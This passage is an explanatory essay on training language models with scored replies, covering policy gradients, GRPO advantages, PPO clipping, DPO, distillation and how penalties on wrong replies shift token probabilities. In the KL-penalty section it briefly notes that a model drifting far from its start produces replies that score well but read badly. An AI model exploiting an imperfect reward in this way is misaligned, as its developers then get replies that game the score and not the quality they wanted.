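# Training language models on scored replies: what correct and wrong answers teach, and why the score concerns the model's own output

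## How a language model learns from scored replies

A large language model is a neural network that takes any stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next piece. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in a vast collection of documents. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that follows a question about the capital of France with the same question about Germany and then Italy. The later stages, called post-training, turn such a model into something a person can use.

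Reinforcement learning from scored replies is a post-training method. A developer gives the model a prompt, such as a question or instruction, and the model writes a reply. A person, a second model or a program then rates the reply with a single number, called the reward. The developer updates the network to make replies with high rewards more probable. The method was central to ChatGPT and, in a later form, to the reasoning models that write out long workings before they answer.

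People who work with this method claim that the model learns from failures as well as successes, that the feedback suits the model because it concerns text the model wrote, and that one score per reply is very little information. All three claims depend on how the training update uses the score, so this section explains that first.

### Writing a reply, token by token

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, drawn from a finite vocabulary (about 32,000 tokens in Meta's early LLaMA models). Given a prompt $x$, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. It appends that token to the text, runs the network on the longer text to draw the next one, and repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end. Because the draws are random, the same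 prompt can lead to a different reply each time.

The probability of a whole reply $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in view of everything before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a reply gets longer. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

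The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent in some state picks an action and collects a reward. It stands for the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to language models: the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network. The result of an action is much simpler to predict than in robotics, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, whereas the same push from a robot can move a cart to different places.

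One can also treat the entire reply as a single action that earns one reward. Lambert notes that most reinforcement learning on single replies works this way in practice, since the reward comes only once the reply is complete. From here on, "policy" means the model as a probability distribution over whole replies to a prompt.

### One training step

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. In each round of training, the current model wrote 8 replies to each of 1,024 prompts, 8,192 in all. A checker marked every reply right or wrong. The update then changed the parameters slightly, raising the probability of some of those replies and lowering that of others, and the next round began with new replies from the updated model. The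 learning rate, which scales each change to the parameters, was one millionth.

When a model learns from demonstrations instead, the developer supplies both the prompt and the reply, which usually comes from a human writer or a stronger model. The update raises the probability of that reply token by token. The model being trained writes none of the replies it learns from. Practitioners call this method supervised fine-tuning and normally do it before reinforcement learning.

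Training on demonstrations and training on scored replies are mathematically similar. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts both into one formula. Each update is an average of directions that make particular pieces of text more probable, with each direction multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 for demonstrations, but for scored replies it depends on the score and can be negative, which pushes the model to make that text less probable. The other difference is that demonstrations come from a fixed dataset, while the model writes the scored replies itself.

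### The objective and its gradient

The aim of the training is to make the expected reward as high as possible, that is, the average reward over many prompts and many replies drawn from the model. For a single prompt $x$ it is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward and the sum runs over every possible reply. To improve $J$, one needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space along which $J$ rises fastest. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so

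$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is useless as it stands, because nobody can list every possible reply. The way out is a fact from school calculus, that the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, or equivalently $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

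The sum is now an average over replies drawn from the model itself, so a handful of samples is enough to estimate it. This average is called the policy gradient. To estimate it, we sample some replies, find the direction that would make each one more probable, multiply that direction by the reply's reward, and take the mean. Since $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, the direction for a reply is the sum of the directions for its tokens, and in the plain version each token's direction is multiplied by the same reward.

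The derivation uses the reward only as a multiplier and never differentiates it, so the reward can come from something with no derivative, such as a program that passes its tests or crashes.

### Baseline and advantage

The estimate is correct on average but noisy. With 8 replies and rewards of 0 or 1, one or two lucky draws change it considerably, and Lambert points out that sparse rewards like these make the noise worse. The standard remedy is to subtract a reference score, the baseline $b$, from every reward before multiplying. The difference $A = r - b$, called the advantage, is how far a reply's reward is above or below what was expected for that prompt.

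Subtracting a constant from every reward looks as if it should distort the gradient. It doesn't, because the probabilities of all replies must add up to 1, whatever the parameters:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A one-parameter example shows how a baseline reduces variance. Let $z$ control the chance $p$ of a correct reply through the logistic curve $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and let $p$ be 0.25. The true slope of the expected reward is then $p(1-p) = 0.1875$. Without a baseline, a correct reply gives an estimate of 0.75 and a wrong one gives 0, so the average over many draws matches the true slope of 0.1875. With a baseline of 0.25, a correct reply gives $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$ and a wrong one gives $(-0.25) \times (-0.25) = 0.0625$. The average is still 0.1875,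 but the variance of a single estimate falls from 0.105 to 0.047.

The baseline can come from a second network, the value function, which is trained to predict the reward a half-written reply will earn. It can also be the average reward of several replies sampled for the same prompt.

### Eight replies, two of them correct

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, uses the average of the group. For a group of $G$ replies with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of reply $i$ is

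$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes 8 replies to a problem and 2 are correct. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual scoring rule for such problems, a reward of 1 if the reply's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.5625 for each correct reply and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1875} = 0.433$. Each correct reply therefore gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong reply gets $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. The 8 advantages add up to zero.

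The same arithmetic for other groups of 8 shows how the weights shift with the difficulty of the problem.

| Correct replies out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct reply | Advantage of each wrong reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

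A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect on the update. If all 8 replies earn the same reward, every deviation is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Wrong replies can score 0 or, as in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, −1 without changing the advantages. The mean and standard deviation change along with the scores, so the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58.

Dividing by the standard deviation is debatable because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all replies are right or nearly all are wrong, where the standard deviation is low. A variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division, so the advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25. Lambert sees a drawback to this, since a strong update may be especially useful on a hard problem that only one reply in the group solves. He also shows that Dr. GRPO is the same, up to a constant factor (8/7 for a group of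 8), as an algorithm that compares each reply's score with the average score of the *other* replies in its group.

In the basic version of GRPO, every token of a reply receives the reply's advantage. If a correct 900-token reply has an advantage of +1.73, all 900 tokens receive +1.73, including those in an error that is corrected later in the reply.

### Where the score comes from

The derivation takes the reward for granted. In practice the two main sources have given their names to two branches of the field.

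In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the preferred one tends to score higher. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_1 - r_2)})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the replies' scores, so a one-point lead corresponds to a preference 73% of the time. The language model then learns from the reward model's scores, with no person rating its replies. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this procedure in 2022. According to Lambert, it used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model, and then 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

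Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the fitted reward model with an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, software compares the final answer with an answer key. For a programming task, it runs unit tests. Developers don't have to collect preferences, but they can't use RLVR for tasks without such a check, which include most requests for advice or an essay. The last stage of training for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek's R1 made RLVR the main part of training, then added a final round that combined verifiable rewards with reward models fitted to preferences. According to Lambert, several developers in 2026 train specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then merge their skills into one model; Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra drew on more than ten.

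*Sailing AI by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, lists further sources of feedback, including compilers, knowledge bases and other language models acting as judges. Some of these judges give written feedback, which can contain more information than a number.

### What PPO and GRPO add

Plain policy gradient has a practical weakness. Generating replies is expensive, so one would like to take several update steps on the same batch, but after the first step the replies no longer come from the current model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that repeated steps on the same data often lead to destructively large changes. Their algorithm, PPO, deals with this by tracking a ratio for each action, which in a language model means for each token:

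$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The denominator is the probability of the token under the model that wrote the reply, and the numerator is its probability now. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10 at the time of writing. If it belongs to a reply with a positive advantage, the update pushes its probability up, and the push stops once the probability passes 0.12. If the advantage is negative, the push is downward and stops below 0.08. Should the probability have drifted the wrong way in the meantime, the clip does not apply and the full push remains.

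Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on 7 simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at 0.2, the method averaged 0.82. With no limit on the change, it averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy, mainly because of a very bad result on one task.

PPO relies on a value function for its baseline. With a language model, this function is usually another network of about the same size as the one being trained. GRPO keeps the clipping and drops this second network, but it requires more sampling. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 replies per question.

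The other addition is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In RLHF the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over replies from the current model. It is zero when the model matches its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and grows as the two diverge, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model that moves far enough from its starting point will produce replies that score well but read badly. Answer keys are harder to exploit in this way, and Lambert observes that many RLVR projects have switched the penalty off. Practice in 2026 is mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role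 of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* includes the penalty in its statement of GRPO, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, omits it.

### On-policy and off-policy

Training is on-policy when the current model generates the replies, and off-policy when they come from an older version of it or another source. The policy gradient derived above is strictly on-policy, because it is an average over replies sampled from $\pi_\theta$.

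In practice, the model that writes the replies usually differs slightly from the model being trained. Reasoning models may write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per reply, and if the whole cluster waited for the slowest reply, most of the hardware would sit idle. Developers therefore have one group of machines write replies continuously, using a slightly outdated copy of the model, while another group updates the parameters. Even with identical parameters, the two groups would compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, because the software for fast generation and the software for training do their arithmetic differently. A common correction weights each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, with a cap (2 in one open-source system) to keep a single unusual token from dominating the update.

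### Pass@k and entropy

Two measurements recur in the experiments on this kind of training. The first, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled replies is correct. With $k = 1$ it is ordinary accuracy. Drawing only $k$ replies per problem would give an erratic figure, so Zhu and colleagues, following earlier work, draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and compute for each problem the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include a success:

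$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For the group above, with 2 correct replies out of 8, this gives 0.25 for $k=1$ and $1 - 15/70 = 0.79$ for $k=4$. The reported pass@k is the average over all problems. Zhu and colleagues measured pass@k up to $k = 256$.

Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. For a distribution over tokens with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. With base-2 logarithms, an even split between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, a split of 99 to 1 has 0.08 bits, and an even spread over a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 15 bits. When entropy is low, the model writes nearly the same thing each time. The original form of PPO allows an extra term in the objective that rewards high entropy, so that the policy keeps trying different actions.

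Two models with the same accuracy can differ in pass@k if one varies its answers more. For example, one model might always solve the same half of the problems and never solve the rest, while another solves every problem half of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at $k=8$ the first is still at 50% and the second reaches 99.6%.

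## The argument for scores over demonstrations

*Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) says a language model can learn how to reply by imitating demonstrations, from rewards, or from judgments, which is the paper's word for written feedback. It groups rewards and judgments as feedback and argues that feedback improves a model more than demonstrations do. According to the paper, the gains from demonstrations shrink quickly as more are added, whereas feedback conveys what is bad about replies as well as what is good, and is suited to the model in its current state.

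The argument needs three premises. One is that judging a reply is easier than writing a good one. If scoring an answer took as much skill and time as writing it, a developer might as well have raters write the answers.

Another premise is that a demonstration shows a model only what to do, while feedback also shows it what to avoid. Training on a demonstration lowers the probability of other replies, because the probabilities must add up to 1, but it does so whether those replies are good or bad, whereas a low score identifies a specific reply as bad.

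The remaining premise is that feedback concerns replies the current model wrote. A demonstration may be something the model would never write, and it does not identify the model's usual mistakes. Feedback has this advantage over demonstrations only if someone keeps collecting it as the model changes. The premise does not apply to some of Xu and colleagues' experiments, which used 1,317 existing judgments from a dataset that was not specific to the model being trained.

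### Checking an answer and producing one

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route through 20 points means looking up 20 connections. Finding a route by brute force may mean trying $19!/2$ candidates, about $6 \times 10^{16}$, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every large network. Formal proofs are similar. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof as a path from a starting point to a conclusion, where the writer has to find the whole path and the checker only has to test its steps.

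Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that developers can make checking easier by doing some work in advance. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but with a good set of unit tests, checking it takes seconds. Answers to a competition problem are trivial to check once there is an answer key. Somebody has to solve the problem to write the key, but the key can then be used to score any number of replies, including those that reach the answer by a method that person never thought of.

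Some other tasks take about as long to check as to do, and some take longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Wei points out that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, while testing its benefits takes years. Advice about a career or a marriage is also slow to test, and nobody gets to see how the other choice would have turned out. A rater can still score such advice within a minute, but the score will mostly reflect how sensible the advice sounds.

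According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions for verifiability: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. Essays and advice fail at least the first and fourth conditions.

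The argument so far concerns tasks in general, but whether language models check better than they produce is an empirical question with mixed results. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step, with human annotators deciding which steps were correct. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A checker that approved every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the share of steps that were correct, so the result shows only that the models did better than blanket approval.

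The premise that checking an answer is easier than producing one is weaker for factual questions. A model without access to sources needs the same knowledge to check a claim about who won an election in 1910 as to answer the question. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work that found no gap between the two when Qwen-2 models answered a standard set of factual questions, though it attributes that result to widely covered facts rather than to a general absence of the gap. It also cites a study of tasks on which models are better at producing answers than at judging them.

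### Two routes from the same comparisons

Suppose a developer has a fixed collection of human comparisons, each marking reply $y^+$ as better than reply $y^-$. The developer can train the language model directly on these pairs, or can first train a reward model on them and then use its scores to train the language model, as in RLHF. The second method adds no human judgement, since the reward model learns about preferences only from the same pairs. It still tends to produce the better language model, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

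In theory the two routes should end in the same place. The standard direct method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes the Bradley–Terry formula for preferences and puts the language model's own log-probabilities where the scores would go. It maximises the probability of the observed choices under

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

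where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. The longer route fits a reward $r$ with the same formula and then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward minus the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, that policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(x,y) = \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the scores of two replies to the same prompt cancels the constant and leaves the DPO formula. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same solution if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the language model can represent the same functions.

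The two routes still produced different results in the researchers' experiments. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open models from 2023, to summarise posts, and used DPO as the optimiser on both routes, with the same starting model, comparisons and settings. On the longer route, the language model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new training pair. With GPT-4o as judge, the longer route had the higher win rate, and the difference stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the researchers cut the number of comparisons.

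One explanation is that a good reward function is often simpler than a good policy. In a maze, for example, a few examples are enough to learn that a good path reaches the exit and doesn't go through walls. Learning the policy directly takes examples that show which way to turn at every cell. Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions, so the reward model becomes accurate with fewer examples than a policy learned directly. The reinforcement learning stage then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward, which is a much smaller set than all policies.

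This account predicts that the advantage should vanish when checking an answer is as hard as producing one. The researchers tested this by shortening the task to two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and the longer route gained only about 1 point. They also replaced the preference judgments with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written reference summary. Scoring by that measure requires the reference, and a model that has the reference can write it out. The advantage disappeared there too. The direct method had not reached its limit in that test, since a second pass over the data still raised its score slightly.

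Both routes learn from rejected replies as well as preferred ones, so the experiment does not compare scores with pure demonstrations. This is an advantage for the first premise, because a difference in information about bad replies can't explain the result. Swamy and colleagues also doubt that fresh replies help in themselves, since the labels on those replies come from a reward model trained on the old data. When they nearly tripled the set of prompts for fresh replies, the win rate barely changed. They concede that they can't rule out such other causes entirely.

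Swamy and colleagues also found that a reward computed from a language model's token probabilities, as in DPO, predicts preferences less well than a separate reward model does. They took this as a sign that the language model has to learn to produce good replies, which is harder than judging them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that it doesn't have to. They trained a model with about 1 billion parameters to tell Hamiltonian cycles from other routes, using its token probabilities as the score. It ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly but could not write a single correct cycle. The score depends on how much a reply's probability has risen relative to the starting model, so a correct reply can go from one in a billion to one in 7 million and score clearly higher than a wrong one, yet still almost never appear. Razin and colleagues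 attribute the weaker predictions to superficial cues in the wording. Their result undercuts Swamy and colleagues' explanation for the weaker predictions but does not affect the tests with two-word summaries and ROUGE-L.

### When a stronger model can show how

The argument for scores is weakest when a better model is available to imitate. In distillation, a smaller "student" model trains on the output of a stronger "teacher", and one demonstration can convey a whole solution. A right-or-wrong score carries only one bit of information per reply, as Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*.

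*Scale or Reason?* (2025) compiles results from two developers. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, against 58.45 for a counterpart trained only by reinforcement learning. The distilled version of a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral also scored higher, but only by 60.71 to 58.91.

Training on demonstrations does show the diminishing returns that Xu and colleagues describe. *On-Policy Distillation*, a report from the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training on teacher-written solutions to 400,000 prompts. The company extrapolated the trend and estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts. But another 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from a later version of R1, reached 86%, so diminishing returns don't set a fixed limit on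 the score.

The company's preferred method combines the two approaches. In on-policy distillation the student writes the reply and the teacher grades every token. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is $\log 0.1 = -2.3$. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the misguided phrases. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from what the student had already written.

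On-policy distillation can take far less compute than reinforcement learning. In Qwen team figures that Thinking Machines cites, both methods started from a distilled model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. *On the Sparsity and Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the method as an emerging third component of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

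When a good teacher model is available, training a small model on scores alone usually wastes computing power. But a developer at the frontier may have no stronger model to copy. Song and colleagues state that distillation is not applicable to training frontier models and that collecting demonstrations from people does not scale. Their claim about distillation is slightly too strong, because a developer can distill its own specialist models into one, though those specialists owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning.

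*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows what a model can learn from scores without demonstrations. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, solved 77.9% of the AIME 2024 problems. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base, solved 39.2%. R1-Zero surpassed the available examples in math, where answers could be checked against a key. It did badly on everyday instructions, which its training had not scored. On AlpacaEval, which rates replies to such instructions, it scored 24.7, against 87.6 for R1, whose training also included demonstrations and rewards fitted to preferences.

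### Scores as a way of choosing what to imitate

A sceptic can accept that checking a reply is easier than producing one and still see no need for reinforcement learning, because one can sample many replies, keep those with high scores and train on them as if they were demonstrations. This method, which Wu lists as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, needs no value function or negative updates.

Training only on the selected correct replies is also closer to reinforcement learning than it looks. In the group of eight replies with two correct ones, selection gives the correct replies a coefficient of 1 and the wrong ones a coefficient of 0. This is the policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. Subtracting a baseline would also lower the probability of the six wrong replies, but it leaves the average gradient unchanged, so the first step on fresh replies points in the same direction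 on average with or without it. The methods differ in noise, and they diverge further when a developer reuses the selected replies for many steps.

Song and colleagues found that selection did worse than methods with a baseline in experiments where models learned from second attempts written after a critique. They attribute this to the fact that failed attempts contribute nothing under selection. The first premise is therefore enough to justify sampling and scoring, but justifying a penalty for wrong replies also requires the second.

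### What a learned reward costs

Without an answer key or unit tests, a developer often relies on a model as judge, and such judges make mistakes. Xu and colleagues trained one that marked an answer of 100 as incorrect and gave 100 as the correct answer. *The Future of Facts* cites work showing that methods that assume checking an answer is easier than producing one become fragile when the checker is imperfect.

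The reward model need not be large. In the summarisation experiments of Swamy and colleagues, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one of equal size. The reward model's errors are a more serious problem, because training on scores can amplify them. A mistake in a demonstration affects the model roughly in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. But if a reward model overrates a certain kind of reply, and the language model produces that kind even occasionally, training will keep making it more common for as long as the reward model overrates it.

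## What a wrong reply can teach: the update step by step

Training a model to imitate selected good replies already works, so penalizing wrong replies is only worthwhile if it adds something. It is not obvious what it could add, because a wrong reply rules out just one text among countless others and doesn't show the model what to move towards. The policy gradient still turns a wrong reply into a definite change in the model, which is easiest to follow at a single token.

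### From one score to every logit

The network does not compute probabilities directly. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary it first computes a logit $z_k$, a raw score that can be any number, and a function called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding 1 to one token's logit multiplies its odds against each other token by $e \approx 2.72$. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

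Now suppose the model draws token $s$ and the reply ends up with advantage $A$. The policy gradient multiplies $A$ by the gradient of $\log p_s$, which is

$$\log p_s = z_s - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_k$ is 1 if $k$ is the sampled token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second term is $p_k$. With step size $\eta$, each logit therefore changes by

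$$\Delta z_k = \eta\, A\, \big(\mathbb{1}[k = s] - p_k\big)$$

A reward raises the logit of the sampled token by an amount proportional to $1 - p_s$, where $p_s$ is the probability the model gave that token, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. A penalty does the reverse. The score on one token therefore changes the logits of the whole vocabulary.

This derivation treats the logits as if training could adjust them directly. In a real network they depend on shared parameters, so an update at one point in one reply also shifts the logits elsewhere.

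### A penalty with the right answer close behind

In this example, a question has four possible answers, each one token long. The model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.50, the right answer 0.30, and the other two 0.15 and 0.05. The step size is 1, far larger than in real training, to make the changes visible. The table compares the effect of a penalty ($A = -1$) after the model samples the 0.50 answer with the effect of a reward ($A = +1$) after it samples the right one.

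| Option | Probability before | Logit change, wrong answer penalized | Probability after | Logit change, right answer rewarded | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.32 | −0.50 | 0.28 |
| Right answer | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.43 | +0.70 | 0.56 |
| Third option | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.19 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Fourth option | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

The new probabilities are the old ones, each multiplied by $e^{\Delta z}$ and then rescaled so that they add up to 1. For the penalty, the products are 0.303, 0.405, 0.174 and 0.053, which sum to 0.935.

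After the penalty, the right answer is the model's most probable answer, even though the update did not contain it, because it was the most probable of the remaining options. The reward raises the right answer's probability further, to 0.56, but lowers the probability of the third option as well as the wrong one. If the third option is another valid way to begin a solution, the model will now produce it less often.

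### When the second choice is wrong too

The penalty worked well there because the model was already close to the right answer. If the model instead gives probability 0.50 to the wrong answer it draws, 0.45 to a second wrong answer, 0.04 to a third, and 0.01 to the right one, the same penalty changes these to about 0.29, 0.67, 0.04 and 0.01. Nearly all the probability taken from the first wrong answer goes to the second, and the right answer stays near 1%.

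If the model next draws the second wrong answer and is penalized, the probabilities become 0.42, 0.52, 0.045 and 0.011. The two penalties have mostly moved probability back and forth between two wrong answers. A single reward for the right answer would have raised its probability from 1% to 4.1%, but the model has to write that answer before it can be rewarded, and a group of 8 replies contains no right answer 92% of the time.

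The average over all possible draws is no more encouraging. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives the exact rate at which the probability of the best reply $y^*$ changes when training follows the true gradient on the logits:

$$\frac{d\pi(y^*)}{dt} = \pi(y^*)\Big(\pi(y^*)\,A(y^*) - \sum_y \pi(y)^2 A(y)\Big)$$

The reply's probability multiplies the whole expression and appears again inside the bracket. With the average reward as baseline, the probability of the right answer in the easy example initially rises at 0.069 per unit of $t$. In the hard example, the initial rate is 0.00014, nearly 500 times slower.

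A penalty therefore shows only that this token led to a bad reply, and what replaces it depends on the model's existing probabilities. This helps a lot if the right token was already the second most likely. If the model gives similar probabilities to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, ruling one out leaves 31,999 candidates.

### Redistribution by prior belief

Zhu and colleagues base their case for penalties on this mechanism. They argue that a penalty barely changes the probability of tokens that were already near certain, moves probability to alternatives that were already plausible under the model, and stops once the model no longer makes the mistake.

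A failed reply of several hundred tokens consists mostly of ordinary words and correct grammar. These tokens usually had a probability near 1, and they receive the same penalty as the actual error. The penalty lowers the logit of a token with probability 0.99 by only 0.01 times the step size, but where the model gave two methods a probability of 0.50 each, it lowers the logit of the chosen one by 0.50 times the step size.

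A penalty passes probability to plausible alternatives, unlike an entropy bonus, an extra term that rewards variety directly. An entropy bonus also pushes down tokens that are more probable than average, but it favours options because they are improbable. In the easy example, a unit step on entropy raises the logit of the 0.30 option by 0.02 and the logit of the 0.05 option by 0.09. The penalty raises them by 0.30 and 0.05. Over a real vocabulary, an entropy bonus raises thousands of absurd continuations, as Zhu and colleagues point out, while a penalty mostly raises sensible ones.

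Their formula has an extra factor of $p_s$ compared with the one above, because they differentiate the sampled token's probability instead of its logarithm. The sampled token's logit therefore changes by $p_s(1-p_s)$ and every other token's by $p_k p_s$. This halves the change for a token with probability 0.50, but for a token at 0.01 it cuts the change from 0.99 to 0.0099, which makes penalties on unlikely tokens look harmless. The factor belongs in a sum over all possible replies, where it weights each reply by how often the model writes it. When the update uses sampled replies, the sampling already accounts for that frequency, so the factor counts it twice. Their training runs did not include the factor, because they used PPO's probability ratio, which has the same gradient as the logarithm on replies just sampled from the current model.

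Under the correct form, the push on a penalized token grows as the token becomes less likely, from 0.50 at a probability of 0.50 to 0.90 at a probability of 0.10. The model also draws the token less often as its probability falls, which limits the effect, but this limit disappears when a developer keeps training on old replies.

Zhu and colleagues say that the analysis carries over to GRPO because the advantage only rescales each reply's update and keeps its sign. That is true of each reply separately. When several replies share the same text up to some point, however, their updates at that point add up, and part of the effect cancels. Summing the logit change over a group at the first token of the reply gives

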